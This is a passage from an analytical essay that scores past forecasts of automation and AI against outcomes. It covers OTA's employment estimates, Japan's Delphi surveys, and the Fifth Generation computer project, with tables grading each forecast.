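OTA was more careful about jobs than about markets. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, another chapter of the 1984 report, describes two ways of estimating job losses. In one, engineers judged task by task which work a machine could do, as Ayres and Miller had done. In the other, economists modelled how a change in one industry affects the others. OTA thought both methods had serious weaknesses and declined to give a total of its own.

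OTA's main conclusion was that automation would reduce manufacturing jobs without a sudden collapse, and that the use of automation could grow without large increases in national unemployment before 2000. OTA argued that demand for goods affects employment far more than the technology used to make them. It also cited a study by Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin at New York University, who had traced what industries buy from one another. If companies bought more computers and robots, building those machines would create work, and the labour force was growing more slowly than before.

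OTA was right. Unemployment fell from 7.5 per cent in 1984 to 4 per cent in 2000, and manufacturing employment declined only slightly. Over the next ten years, the country lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs. Economists still disagree about how much of that loss was due to automation and how much to imports.

OTA's forecast of a shift towards white-collar work within manufacturing was less accurate. Routine operators and labourers became less common, as OTA expected, and demand for engineers grew. But production workers made up about the same share of manufacturing employees in 2000 as in 1984. Companies had also cut office staff.

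Hunt and Hunt's forecast that robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990 can't be checked, because nobody has counted the jobs lost. Assuming two jobs lost per robot, the actual number of robots gives about 80,000, but that only tests the forecast of robot numbers again. Their broader claim, that robots would not cause a general displacement problem before 1990, was correct. Manufacturing employed slightly more people in 1990 than in 1983, and unemployment was much lower.

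The forecasts could be wrong about robots and right about jobs because the job losses they predicted were so small. Hunt and Hunt's highest estimate, 200,000 jobs lost to robots, was about 1 per cent of manufacturing employment. They calculated that ordinary productivity growth, at the slow rate of the late 1970s, would eliminate 4.6 million manufacturing jobs between 1978 and 1990 if output did not rise. Their highest estimate for robots was about 4 per cent of that. The economy had absorbed changes of the larger size for decades because output usually rose.

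A French forecast made the opposite mistake. In a 1978 report to the French president on the computerisation of society, the senior civil servants Simon Nora and Alain Minc warned that computers could let banks and insurance companies do without up to 30 per cent of their staff within ten years. They were right that computers would take over a great deal of paperwork, and the machines spread quickly. But French banks and insurers had more employees in 1988 than in 1978, because customers were opening more accounts and using more services. "Up to 30 per cent" is a loose phrase, but no reasonable reading of it fits an increase.

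Forecasters of job losses therefore had to predict correctly what the machines could do, how many employers would buy them, and how those employers and their customers would respond. Choate got at least the last two wrong. Nora and Minc's forecast failed even though they got only the last one wrong.

### The tally

The table covers the main forecasts that public bodies made, commissioned or passed on, as well as the Carnegie Mellon estimates that OTA drew on.

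| Source | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selected Case Studies* | AI sales of $2.5–8.5 billion by the early 1990s | About $0.9 billion in 1993 | Wrong |
| *Selected Case Studies* | Machine-vision sales of about $1 billion by 1990 | No comparable figure | Unscoreable |
| *Programmable Automation Technologies* | 69,200 US robots in 1990 | About 40,000 | Wrong |
| *Programmable Automation Technologies* | 133,800 US robots in 1992 | About 47,000 | Wrong |
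| *Programmable Automation Industries* | 50,000–150,000 US robots in 1990 | About 40,000 | Partly correct |
| *Programmable Automation Industries* | Robot sales of $1–2 billion in 1990 | About $0.5 billion | Wrong |
| *Programmable Automation Industries* | Automation sales of $20–30 billion by 1990 | Depends on the definition | Unscoreable |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 US robots in 1990 | About 40,000 | Partly correct |
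| Hunt and Hunt | Robots eliminate 100,000–200,000 jobs by 1990 | Nobody counted | Unscoreable |
| Hunt and Hunt | No general displacement problem before 1990 | Manufacturing employment held up | Correct |
| Ayres and Miller | Replacing 1–3 million operators will take at least 20 years | Far fewer replaced by 2001 | Correct |
| Ayres and Miller | Robots replacing almost all operators by 2025 is "conceivable" | "Conceivable" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
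| *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* | No sudden job losses or large rise in unemployment before 2000 | Unemployment fell | Correct |
| *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* | Highly integrated factories will not affect jobs much before the 1990s | They were still rare | Correct |
| *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* | Manufacturing work will shift towards white-collar jobs | Operators declined, but so did office staff | Partly correct |
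| Donovan | A major shift from production workers to technical staff by 1990 | Production workers kept their share | Wrong |
| Nora and Minc | Banks and insurers can cut up to 30 per cent of staff in ten years | Staff numbers rose | Wrong |

Of the 17 forecasts, four were correct, three were partly correct, six were wrong and four could not be scored. All six checkable forecasts of robot numbers, robot sales and AI sales were too high. The four correct forecasts were all predictions that something would not happen soon.

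## Delphi surveys of experts in Japan

Japan's Science and Technology Agency surveyed thousands of specialists and showed them one another's answers, whereas the American robot forecasts came from a handful of people. The agency's first Delphi survey, published in 1971, covered 644 possible developments up to 2000. Cuhls writes in *Shaping the Future* (2016) that officials wanted a shared view of the future to guide industry while Japan was still catching up with richer economies.

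### How a survey worked

For NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), thirteen committees of specialists wrote 1,072 short statements, called topics, in 14 fields from materials to medicine. They aimed to keep about a third of the topics from the previous survey, revise another third and write the rest from scratch. Each topic was supposed to describe a single development, with a numerical target where possible, and respondents estimated when it would happen.

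The committees also had to specify what stage the technology should have reached. "Elucidation" meant that scientists understood the principle, and "development" meant that somebody had met a technical goal, such as building a first prototype. "Practical use" required a first example that made economic sense, and "widespread use" meant that the technology had become common. Unless a topic mentioned Japan, the first success anywhere in the world counted. These rules help a grader as much as OTA's three dates do, but they don't define how well the technology must work. For example, one topic was an "artificial intelligence chip" able to understand and share human emotions, an ability nobody could test.

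Committee members nominated most of the respondents. In August 1996 the organisers sent out 4,868 questionnaires, and 4,220 people replied. In December they sent a second questionnaire with the first round's results attached, and 3,586 people answered it. Of these, 98 per cent were men and about four in five worked in research. Respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic, and NISTEP excluded only the answers of those who said they had none, so it counted answers from people who had only read about a topic. On the manipulation of single atoms, 12 per cent of the 258 respondents rated their expertise as high and 54 per cent rated it as low.

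Respondents chose a five-year period up to 2025, "2026 or later", "will not be realised" or "do not know". NISTEP calculated the median year and the range covering the middle half of the answers from the dated answers alone, which made some forecasts look more optimistic than the respondents were. The median date for completely paperless offices was 2009, but 40 per cent of respondents thought they would never exist, so at most about 30 per cent of all respondents expected them by 2009.

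### What the 70 per cent contains

The surveys have a good reputation largely because of their realisation rate, the share of forecasts later judged to have come true at least partly. For the first five surveys, this rate was about 70 per cent by the end of 2009, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011).

The judges were twelve panels with 135 members in all, and NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) shows that the same panels wrote the topics for the new survey. Similar committees had carried out the earlier reviews, which covered one more old survey each time from 1992 onwards. The panel members knew their subjects, but they were also assessing a programme they belonged to.

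The table shows the results about twenty years after each survey. The figures come from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey*, except those for the 1977 survey, which come from NISTEP. The institute's chart shows 63 per cent as partly realised for that survey, but in NISTEP's own count 63 per cent is the total for full and partial realisation.

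| Survey | Reviewed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Partial results as a share of the realisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1992 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 56% |
| 1977 | 1996 | 21% | 42% | 37% | 67% |
| 1982 | About 2000 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 72% |
| 1987 | About 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 77% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 85% |

The realisation rate, which includes partly realised topics, stayed between 63 and 71 per cent, while the share of topics that were fully realised fell from 28 to 10 per cent. If each partly realised topic counts as half, the rate is 46 per cent for the first survey and 39 per cent for the fifth.

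Half a mark for a partly realised topic may be too generous. In the 1996 review, a topic counted as partly realised if one of its several elements had come true, if part of its requirement had been met, or if its wording was loose enough to leave the answer open to interpretation. Under the last rule, a vague forecast gets credit when it should be treated as unscoreable. For example, respondents in the fifth survey expected AI that mimics the brain's thought processes in 2017. The panels judged in 2009 that this had already partly happened, although no program could then reason about more than a narrow subject.

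The review panels also did not compare forecast years with actual years because, Yokoo explains, the year of realisation was often hard to determine. A topic forecast for 1980 that came true in 1995 therefore counted as a success. According to NISTEP's 1996 review, only 37 per cent of the first-survey topics forecast for 1981–85 had fully come true by 1996, so most were already more than ten years late in at least some respect.

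Cuhls objects to this kind of scoring altogether because a government may reconsider and drop a technology as a result of a survey, or bring one about by supporting it, as Japanese ministries did when they encouraged companies to invest in the fax machine in 1972. The objection has some force for roads and power stations, but it is weaker for the surveys as a whole because the panels named technical difficulty as the most common reason for failure.

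The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2023) used better evidence than the earlier review to check 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent doubtful cases to outside experts, and specialists with forecasting experience made the final decision. The survey again put the realisation rate at about 70 per cent, but it had the same flaw of including partial realisation in that figure.

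### Why later surveys scored lower

The Institute for Future Engineering found that topics about widespread use rose from 19 per cent of the first survey to 27 per cent of the fifth, while topics about scientific understanding rose from 1 to 6 per cent. Widespread use depends on customers and laws as well as engineers, and panels often called these topics partly realised because nobody could say exactly when a technology had become common.

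The bigger change was in how far ahead the respondents looked. Short-term forecasts made up 24 per cent of the first survey's topics and less than 2 per cent of the fifth's. Such forecasts come true much more often. By 1996, 45 per cent of the first-survey topics forecast for 1980 or earlier had fully come true, compared with 9 per cent of those forecast for 1991–95. The later respondents probably did worse because their questions were harder, not because they were worse forecasters. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the second survey had even more short-term topics than the first and still did worse.

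Forecasts about computing did better than those in most fields, as they did in the other large scoring studies. In the second survey, 42 per cent of the information topics had fully come true by 1996, twice the average. The successes Yokoo lists include getting data directly from foreign databanks, which respondents in 1971 expected by 1987, and worldwide hotel and travel booking, which they expected by 1980.

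### AI comes and goes

Respondents could give dates only for topics the committees chose, and the committees' interest in AI varied widely. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) searched about 10,000 topics from all twelve surveys for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent and found 122 matches.

| Survey | 1971–82 | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
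|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics naming AI | 0 | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010, allowing a few years for committees to write the topics. The earlier topics were often fanciful. Four surveys in a row included a topic on hybrid intelligence made by joining circuits to living cells. The chip that shares emotions appeared in three, and respondents rated it less important each time. The recent topics, such as medical diagnosis, drug design and government services, are more practical.

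The 2010 survey did not mention AI, two years before neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. This is evidence of how much attention the committees paid to AI, not of how accurate their forecasts were, because Kishimoto and Tomizawa counted topics without checking whether the forecasts came true. Their search also missed topics that involved machine intelligence under other names, such as translating telephones and nursing robots.

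### Would better experts have helped?

In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise* (1997), Kondo and Hiromatsu analysed the fifth survey, whose respondents included people with little knowledge of the topics. They concluded that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. But about 80 per cent of the survey's forecasts were for 2001 to 2010, so they could not have compared many of the forecasts with what happened, and their conclusion cannot be about accuracy in that sense.

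Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, gave nearly the opposite advice. They warned that specialists working on a development tend to be optimistic about it, and recommended including well-informed outsiders. Specialists were indeed more optimistic in the sixth survey. Respondents with high expertise gave dates 1.5 years earlier on average than the whole group, and they did not give later dates in any field. In the information field the gap was only half a year. For technologies that arrived late, as most of the AI topics graded below did, the top specialists' forecasts were therefore slightly less accurate than the whole group's. This difference is small compared with errors of ten or twenty years, so changing the mix of respondents would not have made these forecasts accurate.

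Germany's research ministry put the fifth survey's questions to German experts and published the results in August 1993. Satō, Taguchi and Kuwahara report in *日独技術予測調査（ミニ・デルファイ）について* that the two countries' dates differed very little, although their opinions of which technologies mattered sometimes differed a lot. The Japanese dates are therefore unlikely to have simply reflected national pride or local fashion. But the two groups could easily have shared a mistake, because both answered questions written in Japan and followed much the same international research. The partners then wrote a smaller joint survey, with roughly half of the topics from each side, so at least the questions no longer all came from Japan.

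### Agreement between rounds

The appeal of a Delphi survey is that opinions converge. In the sixth survey, the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank by a quarter on average between the two rounds. A narrow range does not necessarily mean that the experts had worked out the answer.

Respondents in a Delphi survey can move closer together between rounds without learning anything new about the technology. Kuwahara and colleagues reviewed the psychology and found that unsure respondents look for an anchor, which the group's average gives them. Disagreeing with colleagues is also uncomfortable, and a questionnaire lets people change their minds without losing face. The medians fit this account, because they moved by less than a year on average, nearly always to a later date, while the answers drew closer together. Yokoo and Koshiba found a similar pattern two decades later in *The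 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. The second round narrowed the range in about half of the topics but moved the median in only about a fifth, usually by two or three years.

Some of the forecasts with the strongest agreement failed. On nuclear batteries for Japanese deep-space probes, the range of answers shrank by 45 per cent and the median was 2011, but Japan had not flown one by 2026. The sixth survey's respondents also settled on 2015 for cloning livestock from an ordinary body cell. Dolly the sheep was already five months old when the second questionnaires went out, though her creators had not yet announced her. Yokoo calls this a typical weakness of the method, since a median hides the answers of the few people who foresee a breakthrough.

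Two examples are too few to show that convergence is useless, but until it is properly tested, it is evidence only that the respondents agreed. A test would check whether topics with more convergence had smaller date errors. This would require the actual dates, which the panels never recorded.

### The tally

The ten forecasts below cover translation, speech, robots, machine perception, learning and expert judgement. Because respondents chose among five-year periods, a forecast counts as correct if the event came within five years of the median. It counts as partly correct if only part of what the topic described existed by then.

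| Survey | Topic | Forecast | Actual | Date error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Computers do most judgement work, such as granting permits | 1996 or earlier | Not by 2026 | More than +30 | Wrong |
| 1977 | Machines translate English documents | 1999 | About 1985 for rough drafts, about 2016 for readable text | −14 or +17 | Partly correct |
| 1977 | People program computers by voice | 1996 | About 2023 | +27 | Wrong |
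| 1992 | Multi-purpose nursing robots help with bathing and toileting | 2003 | Not by 2026 | More than +23 | Wrong |
| 1992 | A telephone interprets between English and Japanese | 2008 | 2012 | +4 | Correct |
| 1992 | Scientists explain human memory, recognition and learning, and model them for computers | 2010 | Not by 2026 | More than +16 | Wrong |
| 1992 | AI mimics the brain's thought processes | 2017 | No agreed test | – | Unscoreable |
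| 1997 | A telephone interprets as well as a human | 2012 | About 2025 | +13 | Wrong |
| 1997 | Robots recognise, find and rescue disaster victims | 2015 | Drones help to find people, but humans rescue them | More than +11 | Partly correct |
| 1997 | A chip understands and shares human emotions | 2024 | No agreed test | – | Unscoreable |

Respondents badly underestimated how much a higher standard would delay an interpreting telephone. In 1992 NISTEP reported a median forecast of 2008 for a telephone that interprets in real time. The next survey required one as good as a human interpreter, and the median was only four years later. The Japanese phone company NTT Docomo launched a rough interpreting service in 2012, but machines took more than another decade to come close to a professional. The later forecast was wrong, and Docomo's service does not make it partly correct, because the only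 thing the committee had added was the requirement for quality.

Yokoo lists programming by voice among the topics that failed for lack of demand. That explanation now looks doubtful, because many people describe programs aloud to systems that can process ordinary speech. Earlier systems required users to dictate code symbol by symbol, which few people had a use for.

The forecast about human learning assumed that computers that learn would come from an explanation of the brain. Engineers built them without such an explanation, by training very large neural networks on text and images.

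Of the ten forecasts, one was correct, two were partly correct, five were wrong and two were unscoreable. All five wrong forecasts gave dates that were too early. The ten are not a random sample, because reviewers had already singled out four of them (permits, document translation, programming by voice and brain-like AI) as failures or early successes. The other six come from lists of notable topics that NISTEP published before anyone knew the outcomes. They did no better, with one correct, one partly correct, three wrong and one unscoreable.

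## Programme targets: Japan's Fifth Generation project

The committee that planned Japan's Fifth Generation computer had to persuade the government to pay for it, whereas respondents to the country's Delphi surveys only had to estimate when a technology would arrive. The committee held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981, according to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), which draws on an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research managers. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the project.

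The Fifth Generation planners were implicitly forecasting that engineers could build a very fast reasoning machine, that its speed would let it handle language and knowledge, and that people would then want it. They had some control over the speed, since they could keep funding engineers until the machine reached the target. They had less control over what the machine could do, and hardly any over whether anyone would buy it. The hardware, the applications and the demand therefore need separate grades.

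### The targets

The planners expected Fifth Generation computers to be "in wide use" in the 1990s, as central tools in everything from industry to education and daily life. The Japan Information Processing Development Centre, which had organised the committee, explained why in JIPDEC (1982), an English summary of its preliminary report. Computers had made Japanese factories more productive but had done little for farming, fishing, distribution or public services. Japan also had an ageing population and very little energy of its own. The planners thought computers could help with all of these problems if untrained people could use them.

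Users would speak to the machines, or show them documents and pictures, and get answers in everyday language. The machines would learn, associate and infer as people do. Ideally, they would also write programs from a plain description of what the user wanted.

The computer press published numerical targets in 1982. Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo asking American intelligence agencies how a successful Japanese project would affect them, reproduces several:

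- **Inference:** 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second.
- **Translation:** several languages, a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, with people correcting the rest, at no more than 30 per cent of the cost of human translation.
- **Rule bases:** expert systems with at least 10,000 rules about at least 5,000 objects.
- **Speech:** spoken and written access to those systems, with a vocabulary of at least 5,000 words.
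- **Stored knowledge:** one item found within several seconds in a store of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes.

The plan also included a system for understanding pictures, but JIPDEC gave no figure for it.

A logical inference is roughly the use of one if-then rule. According to Compute! (1983), large computers could then perform at most 100,000 inferences a second, so the planners wanted a machine 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Their target for the number of rules was at least five times the limit of about 2,000 that OTA gave for a practical expert system in 1985.

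### The bet on logic

JIPDEC argued that a computer could not understand speech or text without knowledge of the subject. Every application would therefore need a store of knowledge and a machine for drawing inferences from it, and a faster inference machine would improve them all. Logic programming suited this design because it used facts and rules and could make deductions in parallel. It also seemed likely to make software cheaper.

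The committee therefore made a logic language the link between hardware and software. Engineers would design processors to run it, and programmers would write all the software in it.

The plan's weak point was turning speed into intelligence. Because of the combinatorial explosion, in a problem with ten options at each step, even a computer 10,000 times faster could search only four steps further. People still had to supply the knowledge to narrow the search. The targets included "semi-automated" collection of knowledge, but in 1982 this still mostly meant interviewing specialists.

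ICOT also had trouble with its first programming language, Prolog, which tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. Furukawa called Prolog's inability to describe simultaneous work a serious problem. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, solved it with a language in which each rule starts with a test. The machine commits to a rule whose test succeeds and abandons the alternatives. ICOT built its main language, KL1, on this idea. This made parallel programs much easier to run, but KL1 did not search through alternatives automatically as Prolog did, so programmers had to write the search themselves.

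### What ICOT had built by 1992

At a conference in Tokyo in June 1992, ICOT presented five designs of parallel inference machine, with about 1,000 processors in total. *Parallel Inference System*, its guide to the demonstrations, gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 inferences a second for one processor in the two main designs. From this, ICOT calculated a speed of about 250 million inferences a second for the largest machine, which had 512 processors at full size. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, the Swedish evaluator Tärnlund put the speed at about 100 million. Either figure reaches the bottom of the target range.

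The speed was measured on a very easy task, joining two lists, and Tärnlund remarked that these "may not quite be the original LIPS" (logical inferences per second). The press account of the targets had equated one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even the lowest target implied 10 billion instructions a second. ICOT equated its 250 million inferences with about 3.6 billion instructions, or roughly 14 each. The comparison is a little unfair to ICOT, because its engineers had designed special instructions that did more of the work of an inference. On the fairest reading, ICOT met the lower target for simple inferences in about the ten years it had allowed.

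The Fifth Generation project only partly met its target of a prototype with 1,000 processors, because it reached that number only by counting the processors in five machines together. In 1989 it was further from the target. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) describes a 16-processor machine on show near Chicago and a 64-processor machine that was too heavy to bring.

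The software was impressive. ICOT wrote nearly all of an operating system, PIMOS, in the logic programming language KL1. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) put PIMOS at about 133,000 lines and reported that some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. Many computer scientists had thought logic languages too slow and awkward for such work.

ICOT also demonstrated programs for designing circuits, analysing genetic data, reasoning about legal cases, playing Go and proving theorems. The theorem prover later settled some open questions in algebra. But these were research programs for specialists, and ICOT had nothing like the talking, translating assistant described in the 1981 plan.

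The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa. The ministry had added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. The project produced 382 patents, 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and 100 free software packages, according to Tokyo Weekender, but these totals don't measure how much of that output anyone used.

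### The application targets

ICOT concentrated on parallel hardware and logic, so most of the progress on the applications came from elsewhere. A forecast of what computers will do can be correct even if another organisation builds them.

The target for the size of rule bases proved achievable. By the late 1980s, Digital Equipment, an American computer maker, had a program for configuring customers' machines that contained more than 10,000 rules and ran on the company's ordinary computers.

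The translation target was partly correct. Commercial programs had dictionaries of about the right size by 1992, but their drafts usually needed a lot of correction. The 90 per cent accuracy figure is also less demanding than it sounds. If it means nine words in ten are right and the errors fall at random, only about one 20-word sentence in eight will be error-free (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A translator would have to check nearly everything, which would make it hard to cut the cost by 70 per cent.

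The plan was also partly right about speech. By the end of 1992, American research systems with a vocabulary of 5,000 words could transcribe newspaper sentences read aloud by people whose voices they had not been trained on. But transcribing a question is much easier than understanding it, and the plan required both. Similarly, computers in the 1990s could read clearly printed documents but could not interpret ordinary photographs.

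The forecasts about conversation and automatic programming were more than twenty years too early. Computers that can hold a conversation on almost any everyday subject and write useful programs from plain descriptions became common only in the early 2020s.

### Who wanted the machines

The forecast of demand was almost completely wrong. Tech Monitor reported when the project ended that most of the participating companies had built only one-off prototypes. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, told Creative Computing in 1984 that the real impact would be on personal computers, but hardly any personal computer owners ever used ICOT's technology.

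The main reason was that ordinary processors improved so quickly. In the 1980s manufacturers adopted simpler designs known as RISC (reduced instruction set computing), and sold enough chips to pay for faster ones every year. ICOT's processors had no such market. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, a special machine that starts out four times as fast loses its lead in three years, about as long as it might take to build. Bibel conceded that general-purpose machines might still be gaining in this way, but he was convinced that machines built for logic would eventually become crucial, which had not happened by 2026.

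The 1987 collapse of the American market for symbol-processing computers was an early warning, but ICOT kept building special hardware for five more years. Bibel praised the project for sticking to its long-range goals. But the New York Times argued in a June 1992 story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that Japan's persistence, usually a strength, had become a liability because the computer industry had gone in another direction.

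ICOT also neglected compatibility with existing software, though JIPDEC, which planned the project, had written in 1982 that customers would prefer systems flexible enough to run it. ICOT's machines ran their own operating system and language, and few people outside the project had one of the machines. At the launch conference in 1981, the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions had complained that the planners had not consulted users enough, though he admitted that he might have missed some consultation.

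When the project ended, the ministry gave the software away and paid for two more years of work, mainly to move it to ordinary UNIX computers. Two ICOT engineers, Kumon and Hatazawa, compared the results in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (1994). They found that when the new version ran on several workstations at once, its performance depended entirely on a general-purpose package for passing messages between them, whereas the original machines had a dedicated network for this.

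In 1993, Furukawa still expected inference machines to improve. Based on how fast ICOT's own processors had improved, he projected that one large cabinet could reach a billion inferences a second by 2000. Continuing that trend required funding for new processors, which nobody provided.

The planners were right about parallel computing, since the chips behind the AI systems of 2026 perform thousands of operations at once. But those operations are mostly arithmetic, and ICOT had thought numerical computing was the wrong place to start. *Achievements of the FGCS Project* says that nobody could have reached ICOT's results by simply extending conventional sequential computers designed for numerical work. This may be true of ICOT's system, but it was a poor guide to which machines would later handle knowledge.

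### The evaluators

ICOT invited 21 people from abroad to a workshop on 3 June 1992 to evaluate the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the researchers ICOT hoped to hear from as people who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. Fuchi chaired the workshop, which was closed to outsiders. Ten of the visitors had ten minutes each to give their opinions. ICOT also asked for comments on its own future after March 1993, so people who had supported the project were in effect advising on whether the institute should continue.

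Some of the evaluators had a personal interest in the technology. Ueda's language drew on earlier ones by two of them, Keith Clark of Imperial College London and Ehud Shapiro of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Clark wrote in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the project had delivered much more than he expected. Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, called the project "an outstanding success" but admitted that readers might consider him biased.

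In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) compared the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two ministry officials. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT's life. Shapiro also thought that ICOT's software would not survive without further support.

The evaluators' criticisms deserve more weight than their praise, because people so friendly to the project had little reason to invent faults. Shapiro reported that most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake. Shapiro himself thought ICOT had reached its technological goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. He blamed that failure mainly on how artificially ICOT had developed its applications,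 and thought that people who needed such programs should have built them. Bibel put the project's economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he expected more in the long run.

Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the project's main failure. Tick, who had spent a year at ICOT, thought the project's less obvious success was training a generation of computer scientists. Engineers from rival companies had worked together there, published abroad and earned an unusually large number of doctorates. The New York Times also acknowledged this benefit in its story.

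One guest, the French researcher Michard, writes in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) that he had had no direct contact with ICOT before. But he worked in a different area and mostly left others to assess the scientific results.

Philip Treleaven of University College London, who had worked briefly at ICOT, sent a separate report titled *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He called the project a "major success" but accepted that some of its forecasts about speech had been too ambitious. He defended the decision to rely entirely on logic, arguing that there had been no alternative at the time because neural networks were "a good seven years away".

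Treleaven was roughly right if he meant neural networks that companies could use. But they were already available as a subject for ten years of research, and at least one speaker at the 1981 launch had encouraged the planners to look at biology. That speaker, P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards, warned that designers ignored nature's solutions "at our own peril". Treleaven also noticed that the plan for Japan's next big computing project would be almost identical to the 1981 plan with "logic" replaced by "neural networks". The planners' idea of what people would want from computers had lasted much better than their idea of how to provide it.

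### Goals restated after the event

The project's supporters increasingly described its goals as more modest than the 1981 plan suggests, and the project looks much better if judged by those goals. In 1984 Fuchi said that nobody needed a national project to get short-term benefits. In 1989 he told the Los Angeles Times that the main goal was now parallel processing and related programming, "not language comprehension".

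In 1992 Bibel declined to check the project against the 1981 report, which he called the accountant's way of judging, though he felt the project had met all its core targets. He added that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Tärnlund also said he would judge the research plan and not the vision.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, went furthest, arguing that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". In their view, the government's primary objective was to fund basic research that would benefit the international community. They judged the project by its effect on academic research, its benefits to other countries and how well it supported work that companies would not fund alone, and concluded that it had met its objective.

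Some early evidence supports their view. The 1981 planners wanted Japan to move from catching up with other countries to doing original research. Furukawa's account of their proposals describes the goal as a set of technologies and a prototype, not a product. Shapiro's notes from 1982 also mention a plan to share results with foreign researchers, which ICOT carried out.

But competitiveness was a goal from the beginning, alongside basic research. JIPDEC's 1982 summary lists meeting international competition among the roles of the new computers. It also promises that the project would help the Japanese computer industry, give the country "bargaining power" and make struggling industries more efficient. Bibel's claim of a misunderstanding is also hard to accept, since the planners had predicted wide use in the 1990s and the press had printed ten-year targets for translation accuracy and cost.

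ICOT was probably right to spend its money on parallel programming once speech and language turned out to be too hard. But a government deciding whether to trust the next plan needs to compare all the original forecasts, including those the project later dropped, with what happened.

### The tally

The table covers the main forecasts from the plan and from contemporary accounts of it, and Fuchi's 1984 forecast about personal computers. Ten-year targets were due in 1992, and forecasts for the 1990s were due by the end of 1999.

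| Type | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A prototype makes 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | About 100–250 million on a simple task | Correct |
| Hardware | The prototype has about 1,000 processors | 512 in the largest machine, about 1,000 in all five | Partly correct |
| Hardware | One logic language links the machine and its software | KL1 did this | Correct |
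| Hardware | A personal workstation runs 2 million instructions a second, with a 1-millisecond disk | Ordinary workstations passed the speed in the 1980s, but disks were much slower | Partly correct |
| Hardware | A supercomputer does 1–100 billion calculations a second | Conventional supercomputers did | Correct |
| Hardware | A machine finds a "unit of knowledge" in a huge store within seconds | Nobody defined the unit | Unscoreable |
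| Application | Translation reaches 90% accuracy at 30% of the human cost | Large dictionaries, but drafts needed heavy correction | Partly correct |
| Application | Expert systems have 10,000 rules | Digital Equipment's did by the late 1980s | Correct |
| Application | They accept spoken questions using 5,000 words | Machines could transcribe speech but not understand it | Partly correct |
| Application | Computers understand images and documents in the 1990s | They read print but could not interpret ordinary photographs | Partly correct |
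| Application | Ordinary people converse with computers in the 1990s | About 2022, a date error of +23 | Wrong |
| Application | Computers write programs from plain descriptions in the 1990s | About 2023, a date error of +24 | Wrong |
| Application | Computers learn, associate and infer as people do | No agreed test | Unscoreable |
| Demand | Fifth Generation computers are in wide use in the 1990s | Only prototypes and research machines | Wrong |
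| Demand | Conventional designs cannot meet the new needs of the 1990s | Ordinary processors met most of them | Wrong |
| Demand | The main impact is on personal computers | Almost none | Wrong |
| Demand | Computers are central to all areas of life in the 1990s | True of business and science, but most Japanese homes had none in 1999 | Partly correct |
| Demand | Portable computers and products with powerful built-in computers appear in the 1990s | Both became common | Correct |

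Of the 18 forecasts, five were correct, six partly correct, five wrong and two unscoreable. None of the hardware forecasts was wrong, compared with two of the seven about applications and three of the five about demand. ICOT fulfilled two of the five correct forecasts, and conventional computers fulfilled the other three. If the goal was only to build a parallel prototype and its language, only the first three rows count, and the project's record becomes two correct and one partly correct.

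## Military milestones: Strategic Computing and Pentagon plans

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its plan of October 1983 by choosing three military systems to demonstrate, whereas Japan's planners had started with a reasoning machine and expected uses for it to follow. DARPA worked out what each system would need in vision, speech recognition and decision-making. It then used those requirements to set researchers targets for speed, vocabulary and number of rules, many of them with dates.

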